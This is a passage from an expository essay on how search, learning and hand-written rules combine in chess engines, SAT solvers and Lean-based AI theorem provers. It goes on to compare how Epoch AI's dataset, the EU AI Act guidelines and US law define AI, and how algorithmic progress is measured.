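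AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, dropped the human games and the playouts. Its programmers supplied the rules, the search procedure and the design of a single network that produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of winning. The network started with random weights and played against itself. The program ran a search before every move, and the results became training data. If the network gave a move 10 per cent but the search spent 60 per cent of its effort on it, training moved the network's figure towards 60 per cent. Training also moved the estimate of winning towards the game's result. Samuel's checkers program had also learned from its own searches in the 1950s.

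After nine hours of training on 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. It won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so its evaluation of each position made up for a search a thousand times smaller.

### Playing without search

DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full program rated 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Even so, its rating was close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion.

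In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chess network of 270 million weights to predict how good each move is. Without looking ahead, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was stronger than AlphaZero's network playing without search, but weaker than AlphaZero with search. It was trained on ten million games whose moves the chess program Stockfish had scored by searching, so its training still relied on a great deal of search.

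Both experiments show that a network can store much of what search finds, but that search still adds a great deal. How much it adds depends on the network and the time available, not only on the game.

### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish combined search and learning in the opposite proportion. Its volunteer developers had written its evaluation function by hand and tuned many of the function's numbers automatically through test games. In August 2020 they added a neural network that scores positions inside the ordinary alpha-beta search.

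The network had to be very fast, because the search calls it millions of times a second on an ordinary processor. Yu Nasu had designed this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It has about ten million weights, nearly all in the first layer, where each combination of a king's square and another piece's square has its own list of 256 numbers. The first layer adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the list for the knight on f3 and adds the one for e5. It has to recompute the whole sum only when a king moves.

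The developers trained the network largely on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching. They reported that, in matches against the previous version, the new one typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions until 2023. The search is still hand-written alpha-beta with many pruning heuristics.

### Solving logical formulas

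A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Engineers can translate many problems into this form. In computer chip design, for example, a formula can express the condition that two versions of a circuit give different outputs for the same input. If no values satisfy the formula, the versions are equivalent.

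The basic procedure is DPLL, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It sets one variable at a time and looks for clauses in which every part but one has become false. The last part must then be true, so the solver sets it without guessing, a step called propagation. If every part of a clause becomes false, the solver backtracks to its last guess and tries the other value.

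Take these five clauses:

1. ~a ∨ ~c ∨ d
2. ~a ∨ ~c ∨ ~d
3. ~a ∨ c ∨ e
4. ~a ∨ c ∨ ~e
5. a ∨ b

Suppose DPLL guesses that a, b and c are true, in that order. Clause 1 forces d to be true, and clause 2 then fails. The solver changes c to false. Clause 3 forces e to be true, and clause 4 fails. Both values of c have failed, so the solver changes b to false and hits the same two failures. It changes a to false only after that. Clause 5 then forces b to be true, and all five clauses hold.

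The value of b did not affect the failures. If the solver had guessed 20 such irrelevant variables between a and c, it would have repeated the same two failures for each of about a million combinations.

Conflict-driven clause learning avoids this. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced it in the solver GRASP in 1996. When clause 2 fails, the solver looks up which clause forced d, and combines the two by resolution, the inference step that Robinson had published in 1965. The parts d and ~d cancel, which leaves

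6. ~a ∨ ~c

The solver adds this clause to the formula and jumps back to the guess about a, discarding the guess about b. Clause 6 now forces c to be false, clause 3 forces e to be true, and clause 4 fails. Combining clauses 4 and 3 gives ~a ∨ c, and combining that with clause 6 gives ~a, so a must be false whatever the other values are. The solver reaches this conclusion after two failures, however many irrelevant variables it guessed in between.

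The "learning" in the name is deduction. Clause 6 follows with certainty from clauses 1 and 2, so adding it never changes the answer, whereas a spam filter generalises from examples and may be wrong about new messages. Most solvers also discard their learned clauses after each formula, so they do not improve at the class of tasks, as Mitchell's definition requires. But a solver that kept its clauses for a series of related formulas would resemble the game program that stores analysed positions, which does count as learning. Some solvers also use a true learning method to choose which variable to guess next, based on which guesses have recently led to useful clauses.

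With clause learning and faster propagation, solvers can handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, but random formulas with several hundred variables can still be too hard for them. When a formula has no solution, solvers can also output the deductions that prove it, so that a much simpler program can check them. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about whole numbers this way, with a proof that took up 200 terabytes.

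### Proof assistants

SAT solvers are fast because they accept only a very simple logic. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes this as a trade-off, since a richer logic can express more but is harder to automate. Proof assistants use richer logics that can state almost any theorem in mathematics, but for a long time people had to write most of the proofs.

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof is a kind of program. The following one proves that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r, the chaining rule of the Logic Theorist:

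```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun hp => h2 (h1 hp)
```

Here h1 converts any proof of p into a proof of q, and h2 converts a proof of q into a proof of r. Given hp, a proof of p, the last line applies h1 and then h2. Lean would reject `h1 (h2 hp)` because h2 takes a proof of q and hp is a proof of p. A small component of Lean, the kernel, checks every step like this, so the check doesn't depend on trusting whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

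### AlphaProof

This makes Lean well suited to use with a learned model, whose suggestions may be wrong. A slide at a mathematics conference in January 2025 read "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques". Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard computational problems are, reproduced it in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch.

DeepMind's AlphaProof had already applied such techniques. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. As in Prolog, a state is a list of goals still to prove, but a move is a Lean command that transforms one of them. The work divides as follows:

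- The network proposes commands and estimates how far the current state is from a finished proof.
- A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's decides which proposals to follow up.
- Lean carries out each command, returns the statements that remain, and rejects illegal steps. Training then makes the commands in successful proofs more likely.

AlphaZero can generate unlimited training data by playing against itself, but mathematics has no equivalent. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Faulty translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved one within minutes but took up to three days on others, far longer than the contestants had.

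### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

By 2026 general language models could write long Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but Lean does not accept steps left for the reader to fill in, and only a small part of the earlier work he relied on existed in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof contains no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

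For new theorems, the checker often comes in later than it does in AlphaProof. A model finds an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and then a person or, more often, a model rewrites it in Lean. OpenAI took 17 hours to check its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow this way. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the same job would take people 132,800 hours. That estimate is rough, since it assumes 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as many for a research page, but people would still take far longer if it were ten times too high.

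Being able to check proofs does not make a system reliable at finding them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had solved fewer than one in ten of the problems they were given.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. A person still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than checking a proof. The same is true of proofs about software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, but these proofs rule out only the faults that the stated properties cover.

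### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the theorems from October 2026 concerns SAT itself. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. For 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three parts, theorists had steadily found faster methods than trying every assignment. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record, gave the best proved time in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ, which for 100 variables is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

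The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that such progress has a limit. It stated that there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. Two algorithms have now refuted it. Fortnow explains OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time is about

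2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The exponent still grows with n, but it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports the same kind of result. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both results have Lean proofs, and both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

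Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with three on/off switches and two rules: "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, nobody can count the two halves separately and multiply. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of switches 2 and 3, controlled by a number T:

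(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

Adding up the scores of all eight settings now gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the two halves are independent, and multiplying their counts gives 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5. This is the right answer, although the program never counted the original puzzle directly. A large formula needs a curve instead of a line, and calculating enough of its slopes takes most of the computation.

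The method applies algebra to the whole formula and does not search a tree of guesses. Refuting the hypothesis therefore changes what theorists know about the worst-case difficulty of the problem, but does not change the worst case for backtracking solvers. When DPLL or clause learning finds that a formula has no solution, its steps amount to a proof by resolution. A 1988 theorem by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi, which does not depend on the hypothesis, shows that for most random formulas with enough clauses, the length of the shortest such proof grows exponentially with the number of variables.

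The new algorithms are also useless on real formulas, and both papers state that nobody is meant to run them. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version tries every assignment unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131,071, too many for any computer to store. Szeider also confirms that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound.

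Better engineering will not close this gap. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be for Anthropic's method to beat the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowered that size from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier methods below about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical version would need a different construction. Fortnow goes further in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicting that no version will ever beat clause learning in practice.

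The refutation leaves much of the theory open as well:

- Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their premise, but, as Fortnow points out, their conclusions may still be true.
- Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.
- *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that do gain, such as finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. Versions that require the chosen points to be connected are not known to gain.
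- P versus NP, the question whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose time grows only like a fixed power of n, remains unsolved.

It also does not explain why clause learning works so well on industrial formulas. The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas of each size, and the formulas engineers write are evidently not among them.

### What people wrote, what programs learned and what they searched

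| System | Written by hand | Learned from data or play | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Alpha-beta search, most features and weights | King-safety weights, bonuses from grandmaster games | Chess moves, about 12 half-moves deep |
| SAT solver with clause learning, from 1996 | Propagation and deduction procedures | Usually nothing | True and false values for variables |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Rules and search procedure | Two networks, from human games and self-play | Go moves, by Monte Carlo tree search |
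| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules, search procedure, network design | One network, from self-play alone | Moves in chess, shogi and Go |
| Stockfish, since 2020 | Alpha-beta search and pruning heuristics | Evaluation network, many numerical settings | Chess moves |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean's kernel, contest problems in Lean | Network that proposes and rates proof steps | Lean commands |
| Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Lean's kernel and existing library | Language model that wrote the proof | No fixed tree, since Lean checks what the model writes |
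| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, 2026 | Only the presentation, which people helped to improve | Nothing, although a trained model devised it | No tree of guesses |

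## How datasets and laws now define AI

Chess programs, SAT solvers and proof systems mix hand-written rules, learned parameters and search in such varied proportions that no obvious line separates AI from ordinary software, but people who compile statistics or write laws still have to draw one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a large dataset on AI models, counts only systems that learned something. European Union law also covers some programs that apply hand-written knowledge, but the European Commission's explanation of that law excludes a classic kind of chess program.

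### Epoch AI's rules

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the dataset's documentation, sets three conditions:

- Reliable documents must show that the model existed and mattered to machine learning.
- The model must have a learning component, so it cannot be "a non-learned algorithm".
- Someone must actually have trained it, so a purely theoretical description does not qualify.

Epoch accepts SNARC, the neural-net machine that Minsky built before the Dartmouth meeting, but rejects his doctoral thesis on neural nets because it reports no trained model. Epoch would also reject Shannon's 1950 chess paper, both because the program it described did not learn and because nobody had yet run it.

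Epoch marks some models in its dataset as notable, for example because they have more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best results of their time, or historical significance.

Epoch's dataset contained 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, of which 215, or 6 per cent, dated from before 2010. Epoch calls its coverage of that period "quite sparse", particularly outside deep learning (neural networks with many layers). It took the early entries from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search.

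### Which of the older programs appear

The Logic Theorist, SHRDLU and MYCIN are all missing from an Epoch AI table of models up to September 2025. The table contains only about 120 of the full dataset's 215 models from before 2010, so this doesn't quite prove that the full dataset lacks them, but its inclusion rules would exclude them because none of the three learned.

The table's two entries for the 1970s are the Cognitron, a Japanese neural network, and a piecewise linear model from the University of Kansas. It omits SHRDLU, LUNAR, Prolog, MYCIN and Météo, which date from the same decade.

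The table wrongly lists Samuel's program as "Samuel Neural Checkers". The program was not a neural network, but someone who knew it only from the table would think it was.

The dataset also includes Deep Blue, presumably because its designers tuned some of its weights automatically, but its entry for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) is blank. Even if someone worked out that figure, it would not include the enormous amount of calculation Deep Blue did during the games to beat Kasparov.

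The table includes some symbolic programs because they learned, such as Golem, an inductive logic programming system from 1992, and λ-WASP, a 2007 program from the University of Texas that learned rules for turning questions into logical statements. It omits Quinlan's decision-tree program, the soybean program and CHILL, although they also learned from examples. They meet the rules for inclusion, so the more likely reason for their absence is the table's sparse coverage of early work outside deep learning.

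### Theseus and the chart of eight decades

The dataset reaches a much wider audience through Our World in Data, a website that presents research as charts. Its essay *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) includes a chart titled "The rise of artificial intelligence over the last 8 decades". Each circle is one system, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on the vertical axis.

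For their 2022 paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues included only papers with experimental results and "a key machine learning component". Their data later grew into Epoch AI's dataset.

The earliest system on the chart is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Shannon built in 1950. It found its way through a maze by trial and error, and telephone relays stored what it had found so that it could go straight to the goal on the next run. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) counts each of 40 walls as one data point and lists 40 adjustable parameters for Theseus. The number probably comes from Shannon's maze, a five-by-five grid with 40 places between neighbouring squares where a wall could stand. Epoch puts Theseus's training compute at 40 operations.

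Whether Theseus learned in Mitchell's sense depends on the class of tasks. It got better at reaching the goal of one maze but not at mazes in general, since an entirely new maze would have taken as much trial and error as the old one. Replaying one stored victory does not count as improving at checkers, and by that standard Theseus is a doubtful case. *Scaling up* puts "AI" in quotation marks when it calls the mouse an early example.

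The essay correctly explains that AI systems "that rely on machine learning need to be trained". The chart's title omits this qualification, so the chart looks like a history of AI although it covers only trained systems. In April 2026 the interactive version was still titled *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (Our World in Data, 2026), although the source it cited was about trends in machine learning. The December 2026 version, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, describes the source as "over 3,700 machine learning models". It gives no value for models without a training compute figure, so it leaves out Deep Blue.

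Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also mixes the two names, describing a collection of machine learning models as useful for studying the history and future of artificial intelligence.

### The European Union's definition

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and at first defined AI by a list of techniques. AI was software that people had developed with any technique on the list and that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans. The list had three groups:

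- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, inductive logic programming and deductive engines
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Almost every program in the older traditions would have qualified as AI under the list of techniques in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and so would much ordinary statistical software. Governments and industry objected that the list was too broad, and the final Act of 2024 dropped it. Article 3(1) now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be recommendations, predictions, decisions or content, and must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

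Most of these conditions exclude very little, because all software runs on machines, adapting is optional, and any program that processes its input without manual control has some autonomy. Only the word "infers" is left to separate AI from other software.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the techniques that make inference possible include machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods, which work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation". It also states that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People wrote all the rules in MYCIN, however, so the two statements are compatible only if a program that carries out rules is different from one that draws conclusions from them. The recital does not explain how to distinguish the two.

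The EU's AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version on 29 July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

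### Chess programs and medical expert systems

Paragraph 39 of the guidelines explains the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Its examples include expert systems, inductive logic programming, deductive engines, search, and grammar-based language processing. They closely match the logic group in the 2021 list, with search and optimisation moved in from the statistical group. SHRDLU and Prolog programs would be AI under this paragraph, and the Logic Theorist probably would be too.

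The Commission writes that such systems "learn from knowledge" that human experts have encoded. This stretches the usual meaning of "learn", which doesn't cover a person typing rules into a program.

Paragraph 48 of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act excludes "classical heuristics" from the definition of an AI system. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function, the design Shannon published in 1950. The Commission leaves out such programs because they apply predefined rules without having learned from data, and because they may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn from experience.

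Both reasons also apply to MYCIN, which paragraph 39 includes. The Commission also states in the guidelines that a system need not adapt after deployment, and that autonomy does not depend on a technique such as machine learning. A chess program searches through possible moves, and paragraph 39 lists search. The program also produces decisions that nobody wrote down in advance.

An expert system and a minimax program both keep their knowledge separate from a general reasoning procedure, so that separation doesn't justify the distinction between them. The minimax program's knowledge is its rules of the game and its piece values. If a programmer replaces these with the ones for checkers, the same search procedure can play the new game.

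A better defence is that the Commission did not mean paragraph 48 strictly. The Commission says the excluded groups "may" fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, and it warns that no list can settle a case automatically. This reading makes the text less contradictory, but also less useful to a company that wants to know whether its software is covered.

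The Commission treats some medical expert systems as AI and others as not. Paragraph 39 calls early systems that encode the knowledge of several doctors and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms a "prominent example" of AI. MYCIN fits this description almost exactly. Paragraph 55 contrasts the AI in self-driving cars with simpler systems, and mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that use historical data, scientific data or predefined rules. The Commission does not explain which medical expert systems are AI and which are not. It may have meant to exclude devices that follow a fixed chart of yes-or-no questions, but a long enough chart can give the same advice as a program that reasons from rules.

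The table below applies these paragraphs to programs that the Commission did not discuss.

| Program | Epoch AI's table | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Missing | AI as a deductive engine, but perhaps not as a classical heuristic |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | 430 million training operations | Probably AI, because it learned from play |
| SHRDLU, 1971 | Missing | AI, as language processing based on grammar |
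| MYCIN, 1970s | Missing | AI under paragraph 39, uncertain under paragraph 55 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Listed without training compute | Uncertain, since most of it was hand-written minimax |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ training operations | AI |

### The critics and the Commission's reasons

The day after the Commission approved the draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised how the exclusions treat machine learning. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) concentrates on logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features and is closely related to the spam filter with two weights.

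The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression" (paragraph 42). The Commission accepts that these systems can infer but argues that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It says that long use of a method can be a sign of such basic processing. It also argues that the systems' automatic adjustments improve computing performance rather than changing a decision-making model "in an intelligent way" (paragraph 45).

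The ICCL makes three objections:

- When an authority uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public benefits, training does adjust a decision-making model. By the Commission's own distinction, that use should be covered.
- According to recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The ICCL reads this as meaning that any one of the three is enough, and regression involves at least one.
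- How long people have used a method has nothing to do with whether it infers.

The ICCL also calls paragraph 49 strange, because it excludes systems that the Commission admits "may be classified as relying on machine learning" if a basic statistical rule could match their performance. The Commission's examples are trivial systems that few people would want to regulate as AI, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But the wording could also exclude a spam filter trained on labelled mail, which the Commission gives as an example of AI in paragraph 33, since simple word counts can filter spam quite well.

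The objection about length of use is the strongest, because the EU law tests whether a system infers, which does not depend on the system's age. The objection about regression is also sound for systems that make decisions about people, although paragraph 42 is so badly worded that it may exempt only tools that speed up regression. Paragraphs 39, 42, 45, 48, 49 and 55 nonetheless read the same in the July version as in the February draft.

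*EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, by the law firm Linklaters, criticises how the guidance treats symbolic methods. It points out that all computer programs use logic, so "logic-based" does not distinguish AI from other software, and that some expert systems are just fixed rules. It compares the guidance's test of long use to the idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do. Rich's 1983 definition had a similar effect, but it described what researchers work on, and a field can sensibly move on from a solved problem. That reason for excluding older methods does not apply to a legal duty.

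Linklaters would have preferred a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI. It doubts that the vague definition matters much in practice, because the Act's heavy obligations apply to only a few uses, and the systems used there will usually be AI under any reading. The Commission also states in paragraph 63 that the "vast majority" of AI systems will have no obligations under the Act. This should reassure makers of chess programs, but it is less reassuring in the ICCL's example of public benefits, where a high-stakes decision can depend on a very simple method.

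### The OECD and the United States

The EU took most of its final wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. In November 2023 it added content to the list of outputs, allowed implicit objectives, and introduced the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs.

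The OECD's definition of AI does not exclude systems that use rules written by people. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum includes symbolic and knowledge-based systems, whether people or machines produced their representations. The definition clearly covers MYCIN, and a minimax chess program would be hard to exclude.

United States federal law has two main definitions of AI. A 2018 defence act gives five alternatives, and a system has to meet only one. One alternative covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication, and another covers systems designed to act rationally. The Logic Theorist would qualify as AI under this act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 starts from the OECD's 2019 wording but adds that AI systems perceive their environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the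 models to work out options. This describes a learned system better than it describes MYCIN, because people supplied both MYCIN's facts and its rules.

In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies how to apply the 2018 definition when managing their own use of AI. It excluded systems whose behaviour depends only on rules defined by people, but said no system should be excluded for being too simple. A US agency would therefore count logistic regression as AI but not a hand-written expert system. The classification is nearly the reverse under the Commission's guidelines.

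A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Why a dataset and a regulator can differ

Epoch AI has a good reason to leave out programs that did not learn. It describes its purpose as tracking the factors that drive progress in machine learning, chiefly training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The Logic Theorist has none of these, and its training compute of zero cannot be plotted on the chart's logarithmic scale. Adding MYCIN and SHRDLU would create more rows of empty cells. Epoch AI's *Records* already lacks a training compute figure for most models, giving one for only 1,429 of 3,731.

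Limiting a dataset to trained systems causes trouble only when people present it as a record of all AI, which affects any trend line they draw from it. A title such as "trained AI systems" would prevent that.

Regulators mainly care about what a system does to people. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit does the same harm whether the refusal came from a trained network or from a rule an official wrote. If the law covered only machine learning, an agency could also avoid it by copying a trained model's behaviour into hand-written rules. In the spam example, the trained filter and the hand-written one had identical weights.

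Regulators also have reasons to limit the legal definition of AI. A law that covered every program with rules would include payroll software and spreadsheets. Officials can often read a hand-written rule, explain it and correct it, and general laws on administration, product safety and discrimination already apply to the results. Learned systems add risks that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote those laws, because nobody chose the individual parameters and the training examples may carry over past prejudice.

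The argument from readability is weaker for larger systems. A benefits rule with three conditions is easy to check, but a system with as many rules as XCON is not.

Regulators sometimes need to classify AI systems by their training, as some datasets do. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as large language models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A hand-written program can never reach this threshold, however capable it is, because it isn't trained. The threshold works as long as the most capable general-purpose systems are trained, as they are today.

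## How the choice of definition changes measures of AI progress

### Programs that nobody trained

Charts of AI progress over several decades usually plot training compute, which only trained programs have. Such charts therefore cannot include SAT solvers, which are used to check chip designs, or Deep Blue, for which Epoch AI gives no training compute figure. Improving these programs' performance would not change this.

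The trend in training compute measures the amount of computation used to train AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this amount has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The trend covers that period well because nearly all the leading systems learned from data. In the field's first decades, only a minority of programs learned, so the trend leaves out most of them. It also does not show how capable AI was at any date, or when a machine first managed a task. For example, it includes AlphaZero, from 2017, but not Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

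A common measure of software progress has the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a method that gets the same result with half the training compute is twice as efficient. This measure is undefined for a program that needs no training, because its training compute is zero.

### Grace's six domains

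Researchers can also measure how long a program takes to solve a fixed set of problems, or how well it plays a game with a fixed time per move. These measures work whether or not the program learned. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used records of this kind to compare gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware. Grace was interested in the likely speed of a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and the history of ordinary algorithms seemed a sensible source of evidence.

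| Domain | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| SAT solving | Solvers improved 5 to 15 per cent a year in competitions |
| Chess and Go | Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, Go programs about one stone a year over three; hardware supplied roughly half of each |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, with an unclear share from hardware |
| Physics simulation | Hardware supplied roughly half of the gains |
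| Scheduling and optimisation | Some integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year on the same hardware; other results were less consistent |
| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy became steadily smaller |

Overall, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, so algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the total improvement.

Only one of the six domains was machine learning, and it was among the hardest to summarise. Most of the evidence for the headline figure comes from programs that Epoch AI's rules would exclude.

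Grace warned that the figures are probably optimistic. People write reports about algorithms that have improved a lot, and the physics and integer programming examples had attracted attention for that reason. Competitions are safer evidence because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In SAT solving, surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did.

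### Old solvers on new computers

Grace mostly had to infer how much of the progress came from hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured it by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had a 2.6 GHz Xeon and 128 GB. The table gives the number of formulas each solver solved from the same set of 200, with 900 seconds allowed for each formula.

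| Solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Three new solvers on the old computer solved 106, 98 and 77 formulas, and three old solvers on the new computer solved 76, 71 and 93. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

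On average, old solvers on the old computer solved 53 formulas. A new computer alone raised that to 80, and new solvers alone raised it to 94. Those gains of 27 and 41 add up to 68, but changing both raised the count by 138, to 191, so no single percentage can divide the credit between hardware and solvers. The modern solvers were evidently much better at using a modern computer. GRASP, by contrast, gained only three formulas from twenty years of hardware improvements.

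Several choices affected the result:

- Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that were neither hopeless for the old programs nor trivial for the new ones. They rejected a set from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost all of it in under a second per formula, and recent competition formulas because many were too large for the old computer.
- Developers had often used the chosen set to tune solvers, which could have helped the newer programs but not those written before the set existed.
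- The experiment left out solvers that run many computations in parallel, so it did not measure one of the main ways in which hardware improved.
- GRASP already had clause learning, so the experiment does not count the gain from that invention.

Fichte and colleagues themselves warn that the results might not hold for other formulas or solvers.

### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan under a list of constraints, such as the cheapest mix of feeds that meets an animal's needs. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities, such as the number of aircraft to buy, must also be whole numbers. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers for both from around 2001 with those of 2020. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports that, in this comparison, better algorithms made linear programs 9 times faster to solve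 and mixed-integer programs 50 times faster. Hardware made each another 20 times faster, for total speed-ups of 180 and 1,000.

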